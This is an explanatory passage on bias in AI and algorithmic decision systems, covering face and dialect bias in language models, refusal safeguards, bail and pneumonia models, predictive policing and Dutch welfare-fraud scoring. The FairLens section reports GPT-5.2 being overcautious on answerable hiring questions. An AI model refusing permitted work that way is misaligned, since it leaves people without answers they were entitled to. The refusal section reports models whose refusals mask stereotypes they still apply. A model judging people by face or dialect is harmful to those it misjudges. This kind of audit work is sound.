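GPT-4o picked the competent-looking face in 87.83% of trials, and Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would pick it in 62.65%. They calculated the human figure from ratings that people had given the same faces in an earlier study, because nobody had given people the forced-choice test. They suggest that the models amplify the human bias, but call the comparison a demonstration rather than a precise measurement.

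A forced choice measures how consistent a preference is, not how strong it is. If a model always rated one face 5.1 out of 9 and another 5.0, it would choose the first face in 100% of trials, even though the difference is trivial. People whose opinions varied more would split their votes, even if many of them felt strongly.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate some of the faces on a nine-point scale. The strength of the competent-looking features explained 81% of the variance in its ratings and under 4% in people's. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on forced choice. But variance explained is another measure of consistency, and repeated ratings from one model will vary less than ratings from many people.

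The set-up also encouraged the models to judge. They had no other information about the two people and were instructed to rely on instinct if they were uncertain.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, show that the form of a question can change which group a model favours. They took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and edited only the face, making ten versions of each that varied by race and sex. When asked which of two people looked more educated, GPT-5 tended to choose the man, but when it saw one person at a time and chose a level of education from a list, it favoured the women. The researchers discarded 19.2% of the forced-choice comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer, so the results cover only the questions that the models answered.

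In another task, the models received an occupation, a short biography and a portrait, and recommended a salary. Changing only the face could change the recommended salary, especially for chief executives. The size and even the direction of these differences varied between models and occupations.

GPT-5's 97.04% is therefore closer to a measure of what happens when two applicants are otherwise equal. It doesn't mean that a competent-looking applicant would beat a better-qualified one 97% of the time. The result is still serious, because ranking is a series of forced choices and shortlists often contain people with similar qualifications. If many employers use the same model, the same people may lose every close contest, whereas human recruiters' prejudices differ somewhat.

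Lehr, the first author, works for Cangrade, a company that sells hiring assessments and could benefit from doubts about general-purpose models. Replication by others would therefore be useful, but Lehr's employment is a weak reason to dismiss the findings, because the data and transcripts are public, the other two authors work at universities, and Chen and colleagues found that faces affected judgements in a study with different pictures and questions.

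### Judging people by their dialect

Text can have the same effect without a photograph. Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge a speaker from recordings in two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to different adjectives. They also used unmatched tweets, because speakers of different dialects often write about different things. Their main results combine both kinds.

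Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with words such as "intelligent" and "brilliant". When it was asked to describe the writers of tweets in African American English, its top words included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant", although the prompt never mentioned race. Across the models, these hidden associations most resembled the stereotypes that white American students reported in 1933.

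The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models linked African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with jobs such as professor and economist. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures can't predict the effect on a real verdict. But the matched pairs differed only in dialect, which a fair judge would ignore.

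Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no preference training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They scored the models' top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for African Americans as a named group rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for writers of African American English rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that chance could explain. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. But the results are consistent with raters penalising only the prejudice they can see. Larger models also understood the dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers.

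A later study, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the bias in three newer models, which scored the same 2,019 pairs on 12 traits. The models generally gave the standard English versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. The gaps were mostly small to moderate when the models scored one tweet at a time, and larger when they scored both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size was about 52% higher when the versions were scored together.

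Naming the dialect made the bias worse for two of the models in the side-by-side test. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier finding that open prejudice had faded. But the two results are compatible, because asking a model to describe African Americans is a different task from telling it which of two texts is in their dialect. The newer study also asked about the tweets rather than the people who wrote them. The largest gaps were in scores for sophistication and articulacy, and a low sophistication score may partly reflect the informality of the writing.

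### Refusal as a safeguard

Companies train their models to refuse some requests to judge people. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tests whether such refusals mean that a model has no stereotype to apply. It uses AI-generated faces to avoid altering pictures of real people.

A Gemini model and an OpenAI model consistently refused to say whether a person in a photograph was gay or straight. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, they refused 92% and 91% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to edit 1,002 faces so that the person would "look gay" or "look straight", without adding flags, symbols or extra people. Gemini refused almost none of these requests. The OpenAI model still refused between 17% and 30% after five attempts, depending on the collection of faces. It refused requests containing "gay" more often than those containing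 "straight", and sometimes refused a request it had just carried out.

Newly trained classifiers told the two sets of edited pictures apart with 83% to 88% accuracy, so the models' edits reflected a consistent picture of what a gay person looks like. The same kinds of classifier scored close to 50% on two batches made with the same request. Differences in background, zoom and expression did not explain the higher accuracy. For women's faces, the classifiers relied heavily on hair, which matches an old stereotype that lesbians have short hair.

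The 83% to 88% figure measures how consistently the models draw a stereotype, not whether anyone can recognise real gay people by their faces. The models also applied the stereotype when nobody asked for it. The researchers gave the edited pictures back to the models without mentioning sexual orientation and asked for a short description of each person as a character in a novel. The models more often gave the "gay" versions jobs in fashion and theatre, and the "straight" versions sports such as soccer.

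Both models complied even more often with requests to make someone look as if they did or did not have a criminal record, carrying out more than 97% of them. Classifiers distinguished the two sets of results with 71% to 87% accuracy. Datta and colleagues conclude that refusal risks being a "fig leaf".

Refusals also depend on wording. Haq and Saldías gave two smaller models requests on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often if the user said he was a Black man, but almost never if the request imitated African American English. The researchers wrote the imitations themselves, so real speakers might get different results. But a safeguard that reacts mainly to explicit words will miss the many cases where a person's background shows only in how they write.

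### Questions that a face can't answer

A model can respond honestly by refusing or by answering "Cannot tell". In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) tested whether eight models would answer "Cannot tell". They paired 1,505 photographs of real faces with multiple-choice questions about hiring, law and health. Many of the questions, such as whether the person was a criminal, a security threat or in pain, couldn't be answered from a face, so "Cannot tell" was the expected answer.

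On a set of questions about people's roles and condition, Llama 3.2 Vision gave a definite answer 99% of the time, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5.2 and 5.4% for Ovis2.5, a fairly small open model. Training on human material therefore does not make unsupported judgements unavoidable. Llama's rate differed by only 0.7 percentage points between demographic groups, the smallest gap of the eight models, so an audit that compared only these rates across groups would have ranked the worst model first. But its rate of unfavourable answers differed between groups by an average of 6.2 points, the largest gap in the study.

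A model can also be too cautious. Of the 21 hiring questions, 15 stated that the candidate was qualified, experienced or had done well, which was enough information to answer them. GPT-5.2 gave the expected answer to only 67.4% of the hiring questions. It would have scored at least 71.4% if it had answered all 15 correctly, so it must have got some of them wrong.

In *Judging by Appearances?*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) audited four small open vision-language models by asking them whether a court should grant bail, given a case description and a photograph of the accused. No collection of real cases with photographs was available, so they combined facts from Indian bail cases with unrelated mugshots from Illinois, pairing each case with faces of Black and white men and women. The table shows how often the models agreed with the judge.

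| Model | As released | With similar past cases in the prompt | With past cases and further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 42.0% | 58.1% | 68.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 48.1% | 52.4% | 75.7% |
| Idefics3 | 46.8% | 57.0% | 72.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 58.1% | 65.3% | 68.5% |

The paper's other figures imply that the judges had granted bail in about 63% of the cases. A rule that granted bail to everyone would therefore have been more accurate than all four off-the-shelf models, and more accurate than three of the four even when they could consult past cases. Checking the models' stated confidence would not have caught most wrongful denials of bail, because the models reported high confidence in about 68% of them.

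The models apparently made these errors because they handled the text badly. Despite the paper's title, the photographs don't seem to have been the cause, since results hardly differed between the four groups of faces and none of the differences was statistically significant. Something else about a face, such as how trustworthy it looks, could still have influenced the models, but the audit did not test for that. The audit also treats the judge's decision as correct, although that decision doesn't show whether the accused would have returned for trial.

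### Which remedies help

A model's refusal to classify people is useful because it stops some users from getting a judgement they would have acted on. But the evidence from edited faces shows that a company or regulator can't treat refusal as proof that the underlying association is gone. Refusal also doesn't help with requests that look harmless, such as ranking five applications that happen to include photographs.

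In the dialect study, Kondapally and colleagues found that instructions to be fair, which are easy to add, reduced the gaps in side-by-side comparisons, but the results depended on the wording and varied between runs. They also trained one model to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others. Anyone who relies on either method needs to test it on the traits and format they will use. Scoring each person separately, on a fixed scale, also seems safer than asking the model to compare people.

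Removing photographs works much better, since the model then has no face to judge. Lehr and colleagues recommend excluding facial images from high-stakes decisions. Covering up only the obvious signs of race or sex would leave other features that can affect a model's choices. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) changed one feature at a time in AI-generated portraits and had six open models choose between pairs of words such as "honest" and "fraudulent". Age and body type affected the choices more than ethnicity or gender did. Among the features that people can change, clothing style had the largest effect, though the clothing pictures showed the whole body and the originals showed only the head and shoulders. A hiring decision rarely needs information about any of these features, so leaving out the whole picture is simpler than editing it.

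Dialect is harder to remove because it is part of what the person wrote. An employer could have a program translate every application into standard English first, but the translation could introduce errors that affect one group. Haq and Saldías cite research in which language models often distorted the feeling of texts in African American English. Translation would also leave differences in subject matter, which can reveal a person's background.

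Asking the model to explain itself does little to make it base its answers on evidence. When Chen and colleagues required a short reason with each multiple-choice answer, the overall pattern of answers hardly changed.

Restricting what the model may use is more useful. An employer hiring a forklift driver could ask the model to copy the lines that state each applicant's licence and years of experience, and to write "not stated" for anything missing. A person can check those lines against the application in a few seconds. The model then does a task that the text can support, and the employer, who knows what the job requires, decides how much each fact should count. If the employer still wants the model to score people, it should first test whether changing only the photograph or the dialect changes the scores.

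## Turning a score into a decision

A classifier can predict its label well, from evidence that has a real connection to the outcome, and still lead to bad decisions, because the label describes what happened under past decisions and the organisation is using the score to make a new one.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program learned a set of readable rules, including one that assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of death.

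Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. People with asthma also often seek care sooner, according to slides from a talk by Caruana (2017). If a hospital had sent these patients home because of their low risk scores, it would have denied them the care that kept their risk low.

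A held-out test would not have revealed the problem, because the held-out patients showed the same pattern. An external test might have missed it too, if other hospitals treated asthma the same way. In later slides, Caruana (2022) points out that a model gains accuracy on the test set by learning such patterns, and describes the same model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will do under the usual care, whereas a doctor has to decide what care to give.

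Neural networks were the most accurate programs in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. The researchers knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they couldn't see what else it had learned. It might, for example, have learned to predict a lower risk for pregnant women, if they too had received prompt and intensive care. The researchers chose logistic regression because they could find the weight for asthma and change it by hand.

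Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed the records of 14,199 of the patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used a newer model that draws a separate curve for each input, so that a doctor can inspect each one. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843 on the same patients. In this model too, asthma lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can delete or redraw the curve for asthma. But deleting it treats asthma as harmless, and the records can't show how to redraw it, because they include few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

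### Predicting the effect of an action

Let Y be 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise. A classifier trained on past records estimates E[Y | X], the death rate among people with inputs X under whatever care they received. The choice between hospital and home depends on a different quantity:

E[Y(home) − Y(hospital) | X]

Here Y(home) and Y(hospital) are the outcomes the same patient would have at home and in hospital. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die in hospital and 25% would die at home, while in another group 10% die in hospital and 12% would die at home. A classifier trained on hospital records would score the other group as twice as risky. But admitting 100 patients from each group would prevent 20 deaths among the asthmatic patients and two in the other group.

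The second quantity is harder to estimate because each patient goes to only one place. Estimating it requires a randomised trial, or records in which similar people received different treatment for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care is usually unethical.

The same distinction applies outside medicine. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) give the example of a student who is very likely to leave college because they plan to move to another city. Extra tutoring would do more for a lower-risk student who is struggling with the work. An action can also change the outcome the score predicts. Setting high bail because someone seems likely to reoffend can make them more likely to do so.

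Wang and colleagues found no real policy problem that needs only a prediction, although some economists argue that many do. The economists' example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which depends on the chance of rain and does not affect it. A forecast is enough in that case because everyone already knows what an umbrella does. Few organisations know as much about the effects of tutoring, bail or a visit from a social worker.

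### Who bears the errors

Most scores lead to action only above some threshold, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis alarm on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Threshold | False alarms (of 900 without sepsis) | Misses (of 100 with sepsis) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 270 | 20 |
| High | 90 | 50 |

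With the high threshold, 180 fewer patients get needless tests and nurses have less work, but the alarm misses 30 more patients who have sepsis. The low threshold is better if a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm (180/30). Accuracy can't show which threshold is better, because it counts both errors as equally bad. It is 71% at the low threshold and 86% at the high one, so a developer who maximised accuracy would choose the high threshold and leave half the sepsis cases undetected.

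In a bail decision, the two kinds of error harm different people. A false alarm keeps someone in jail who would have stayed out of trouble, while a miss harms whoever becomes the next victim. A judge can expect blame for releasing someone who reoffends, but nobody learns which of the detained would have done no harm. This gives a judge a reason to prefer a low threshold for detention, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does.

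A threshold that suits one place may not suit another. Wang and colleagues describe the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial decisions built on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. The same score means a much lower risk there, so courts detain too many people.

A weak classifier may have no good threshold. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside test of a widely used sepsis alarm from Epic, an American health-software company. The alarm missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Lowering the threshold would have caught more cases but also raised more alerts, and staff who receive too many alerts start to ignore them.

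### Feedback loops

Decisions also affect the data a classifier later learns from. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 offences in district A and 40 in district B. Ten patrols go out each round. Each finds one offence wherever it goes, and nobody records offences elsewhere. The table shows the total records for A and B under two rules.

| After round | All patrols go where records are higher | Patrols split in proportion to records |
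|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| 1 | 70 and 40 | 66 and 44 |
| 2 | 80 and 40 | 72 and 48 |
| 3 | 90 and 40 | 78 and 52 |
| 5 | 110 and 40 | 90 and 60 |

Under the first rule, district A's share of recorded crime rises from 60% to 73% in five rounds and would reach 93% after 50. The second rule leaves the error unchanged. Under both rules, the police keep finding crime in A, which seems to confirm the forecast.

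In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved similar results for a random model. Each day one officer visits one of two districts, chosen at random in proportion to past records. If crime is equal, the long-run split of visits is random, and its likely range depends only on the starting records. If district A starts with 60 records and B with 40, A's share usually settles between 50% and 70%. If crime differs even slightly, so that a visit has a 10% chance of finding an offence in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually visits only the district with more crime.

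Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is there, but in the model they don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a percentage of the offences that patrols find in each district, equal to the percentage of patrols sent there. With 60% of patrols in A and 40% in B, police would discard enough of the six offences found in A and the four found in B that each district added 2.4 to the records on average, so the districts' shares of the records would gradually converge. The correction assumes that officers and residents record crime equally well everywhere.

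In the best-known study with real records, *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor, on drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California. They estimated from a national health survey that drug users were spread fairly evenly over the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have sent extra patrols to Black residents' neighbourhoods at roughly twice the rate for white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime, the forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the places already targeted.

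Critics objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the human-rights data group HRDAG, Lum answered that drug crime was the only kind for which a survey offered a check on police records, and that the feedback would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. The second point is right given the 20% assumption, but the study did not measure how much more crime extra patrols find. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, also noted that the study used none of the company's actual predictions.

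A field trial in Los Angeles provides some contrary evidence. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, randomly assigned to be either an algorithm's map or a human analyst's. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found that the ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's target areas had about twice as many arrests as the analyst's, but they also had roughly twice as much recorded crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

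Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but random assignment makes their result hard to dismiss on that ground. The comparison is a greater limitation, because an analyst working from the same police records may share the algorithm's bias. The algorithm's days and the analyst's days also added to the same records, so the trial could not show whether a feedback loop was building up over the months.

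More recent evidence comes mostly from simulations. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) modelled Baltimore and found that patrols were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day. The danger of a feedback loop is well established for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession. It is much less certain for burglary, although *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that people's readiness to report crime also varies.

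### Human reviewers

Organisations often respond to such worries by having a person make the final decision. This helps if the reviewer has relevant information that the classifier lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg would not predict a visit this Friday.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a way to find cases where experts' judgements can improve an algorithm's predictions. The method groups cases that no algorithm of a chosen kind can distinguish, then checks whether experts' judgements still track the outcomes within each group. On chest X-rays, algorithms did better than doctors on average, but doctors' judgements could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. The method identifies these patients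 in advance, so a hospital could send their cases to a doctor and leave the rest to the algorithm.

A reviewer with better information may not use it. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people tended to trust an algorithm's prediction over human judgement. The doctors in the health-cost study could examine their patients, yet they barely changed the racial make-up of the group that the algorithm had selected. Reviewers may also ignore good advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial of a tool that estimated how much each programme would help a jobseeker, as a decision tool should, and recommended the most helpful one to employment counsellors. The counsellors largely disregarded it.

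If reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the score, an organisation can count how often the score changes their minds. It can also follow up cases where they overrode the score to check whether the reviewer or the score was right. The second check fails when the override prevents the outcome from being observed. For example, if a judge detains someone the tool rated safe, no one can see what that person would have done if released.

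### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues go further and question the whole practice of deciding about people by predicting their future. They call it predictive optimisation when an organisation uses machine learning to predict an individual's future and bases a decision about that person on the result. Forecasts of where crime will occur fall outside the definition, because they concern places. The paper lists seven recurring faults:

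1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
2. The recorded outcome differs from what the organisation cares about. A count of sales, for example, leaves out how an employee treats customers.
3. The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge.
4. Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. A simple model with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
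5. Changing the algorithm can't remove unfair differences between groups that arise from their circumstances.
6. Proper explanations and appeals cost the time that automation was supposed to save.
7. People change their behaviour to suit the score. One proposal would have allocated donor kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have ranked higher, which gave them less reason to look after their kidneys.

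*Against Predictive Optimization* examines eight important systems, including COMPAS and the Allegheny child-welfare tool, and finds at least partial evidence in every system of every fault it describes. It concludes that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show how they avoid these faults. As alternatives, it suggests simple published criteria, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or making the resource less scarce.

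The list is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how large each fault is. For some systems, the evidence consists of Wang and colleagues' own reasoning or studies of similar tools. People who decide without an algorithm also rely on poor proxies and treat groups unequally. Wang and colleagues accept that a system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm, so their case depends on how well the alternatives perform, which researchers have studied for nearly a century.

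### The record of statistical rules

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces this evidence to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess gave each prisoner one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended. Of the 25 with fewer than five points, 19 reoffended. Burgess also compared a rule based on these points with two prison psychiatrists. The rule's predictions of success were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Its predictions of parole violation were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", but the rule had to classify everyone.

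Meehl collected more such comparisons in a 1954 book and found that statistical rules were seldom worse than experts and often much better. Later reviews had similar results. In a 2000 review of 136 comparisons, rules were clearly better in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in under 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, rules did better in 52% and experts in 10%.

Recht argues that the terms of the contest make this result almost inevitable. The question has a few fixed answers, both sides receive the same machine-readable data, and the judges score them on their average performance. If 30 of 100 people with identical records reoffend, forecasting a 30% chance for each of them gives the smallest average squared error. An expert who sees only those records can't do better, and a rule that counts past cases will come close as long as the future resembles the past.

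This is why a well-made rule is hard to beat on these terms. Its advantage still matters, because courts and parole boards answer yes-or-no questions about thousands of people, and the people they misjudge suffer for it. Recht accepts that rules are useful for such questions but warns that they go out of date and that professionals who always defer to them lose their skill.

The record also doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' first objection. A rule that gave asthmatic patients a low risk of death would have done well in Meehl's comparison, because it correctly predicted what happened under the usual care. Burgess had a stronger case, because a parole board wants to know what men do after release, and the records of released men show that. A statistical rule is therefore a strong candidate when the records show what happened after the action under consideration was taken with people like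 those the rule will be applied to.

### When better prediction is worth paying for

Even a sound prediction may be a poor use of money. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare two ways an agency can find the people in greatest need, by improving its predictions or by hiring more staff to assess more people.

Suppose an agency wants to find the neediest 20% of a population and can assess only 20% of it. Its predictions explain 25% of the variance in need. If need and the prediction errors follow bell curves, as in the paper's model, the agency will find about 44% of the people it is looking for. Raising the explained variance to 35% would increase the share found to 49%. Assessing 30% of the population with the original predictions would instead increase it to 58%.

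Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that better prediction helps most when existing predictions explain almost none or almost all of the variance. Most current systems fall in between, at around 20%. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers gave similar results. An agency still has to compare costs, since a better model may be cheaper than more caseworkers. The analysis assumes that an unnecessary assessment is harmless, which is reasonable for an offer of help but not for a fraud investigation.

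Waiting for better data can also do harm. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an agency that learns more about each person over time. But the people at highest risk, who are also the easiest to identify, are the first to lose their homes or drop out of school. The agency's ranking of the people who remain can therefore get worse even as its prediction for each of them improves. In the model, acting early is better when risks are very unequal or the budget is large.

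Results from real programmes are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out found little or no effect. The Georgia trial tested the predictions and the advising together, so some or all of the gain may have come from the advisers.

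## Welfare fraud scoring and the harm it did

Several European welfare agencies have used classifiers to choose whom to investigate for fraud, and innocent people have suffered as a result. Part of the harm came from rules that people wrote and from what officials did with the names they received, though news reports often blame "the algorithm" for all of it.

These systems share a weak label. Fraud means deceiving the agency on purpose, but a case file often shows only that a claim was wrong. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tries to separate the two, but it relies on officials' suspicions. It counts an overpayment as fraud if it suspects intent and as claimant error if it doesn't, according to NAO's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026). DWP estimated £6.8 billion of fraud and £2.0 billion of claimant error for 2025–26.

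### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by several news organisations. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

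A learned classifier helped choose which parents to investigate. The Dutch data protection authority criticised it for using parents' income and whether they were Dutch nationals. Foreign parents might make more mistakes on a form because they read less Dutch, or have more mistakes on file because officials had checked them more often, and neither suggests that they intended to cheat. But the model was only one of several ways of selecting parents, and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, says it is still unclear how large a role the model played.

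Much of the damage came from officials treating small faults, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit. This rule was not machine-learned. A better classifier might have sent fewer of these parents to an investigator, but those it did send would have faced the same demand. In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each wronged parent, and parents with larger losses can apply for more.

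### Rotterdam

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank them by their supposed risk of fraud. Journalists from WIRED and Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model, its code and its training data, and published their findings in Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

The learned part consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a person. Their combined results gave a score between 0 and 1. City staff set the cut-off so that anyone in the top 10% could face investigation. The city selected an average of about 1,000 people a year this way. Officials then checked their documents or, in some cases, searched their homes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits.

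The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, command of Dutch, the length of the person's last relationship and whether they played sports. Fifty-four of them came from caseworkers' opinions. The program converted any written comment to 1 and a blank field to 0, so praise for an applicant's motivation had the same effect as a complaint about the lack of it.

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, some at random and others after anonymous tips or checks on a particular group. About half were labelled "fraud", a label that included honest mistakes. Random checks found breaches by only 21% of recipients. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample, yet being young raised the score more than anything else.

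In the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If that means it found breaches 1.5 times as often as random checks, about 32% of the people it selected had broken a rule, and the other two thirds had done nothing wrong.

To see what affected a score, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the data, listed everyone as male in one and female in the other, and scored both. The model flagged the female versions 1.25 times as often. In a similar test, it flagged people with poor Dutch 2.22 times as often as people with good Dutch. The journalists also took a typical 30-year-old man and changed his record step by step to match two invented people. He started at rank 16,815, and anyone ranked above 27,000 was at risk of investigation.

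| Changes towards "Sara" | Rank | Changes towards "Yusef" | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,815 | None | 16,815 |
| Female | 21,357 | Migrant who speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 20,211 |
| Two children | 23,491 | Lives with flatmates in a mostly migrant district | 25,456 |
| Single after a long relationship | 26,758 | Caseworker doubts he will find work | 28,746 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 28,717 | | |

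The trees combine traits, so the size of each step depends on what else is in the record, and being female would not move everyone up 4,542 places. The city withheld the fraud labels, so the journalists could not check whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. But the table shows that someone could reach the investigation list through their circumstances, without doing anything suspicious.

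Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after an external review and its own tests. It later accepted that the model was biased and said that no version could be completely free of bias.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about these failures and tried to avoid them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city wanted to keep people out of debt, since applicants have to repay any benefit they were not entitled to. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations of new applications. It hoped a model could select fewer people to investigate and be right more often.

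Smart Check was the same readable kind of model that revealed the misleading rule about asthma. It used 15 inputs, such as assets, housing and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Amsterdam trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, with "worth investigating" as the label, and admitted that the labelling was open to interpretation. People set the threshold for a flag at 0.56. The city's register entry, *Researchworthiness*, states that an enforcement officer would check each flag, a second would investigate if necessary, and a third employee would decide on the benefit.

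The city also had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports, which tested Smart Check with the city's help, reported these results for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
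| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

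The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the remaining cases. This almost closed the gap in wrong flags between the two groups, but it widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong, and full-time parents fared worse. If caseworkers had been too strict with non-Western applicants, the reweighting could also have corrected for that bias in the labels, but the city had no independent record that could show whether they had been.

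Several official bodies and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents benefit recipients, objected. The city responded by dropping some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to end the project altogether, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

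In 2023 the city ran a live pilot of the model on nearly 1,600 applications. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem barely changed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had the label "worth investigating", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this easily. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged 160 people, for example, a 22% gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men. If equal numbers of women and men applied and the model had no bias, a gap at least that large would still occur more than one time in five.

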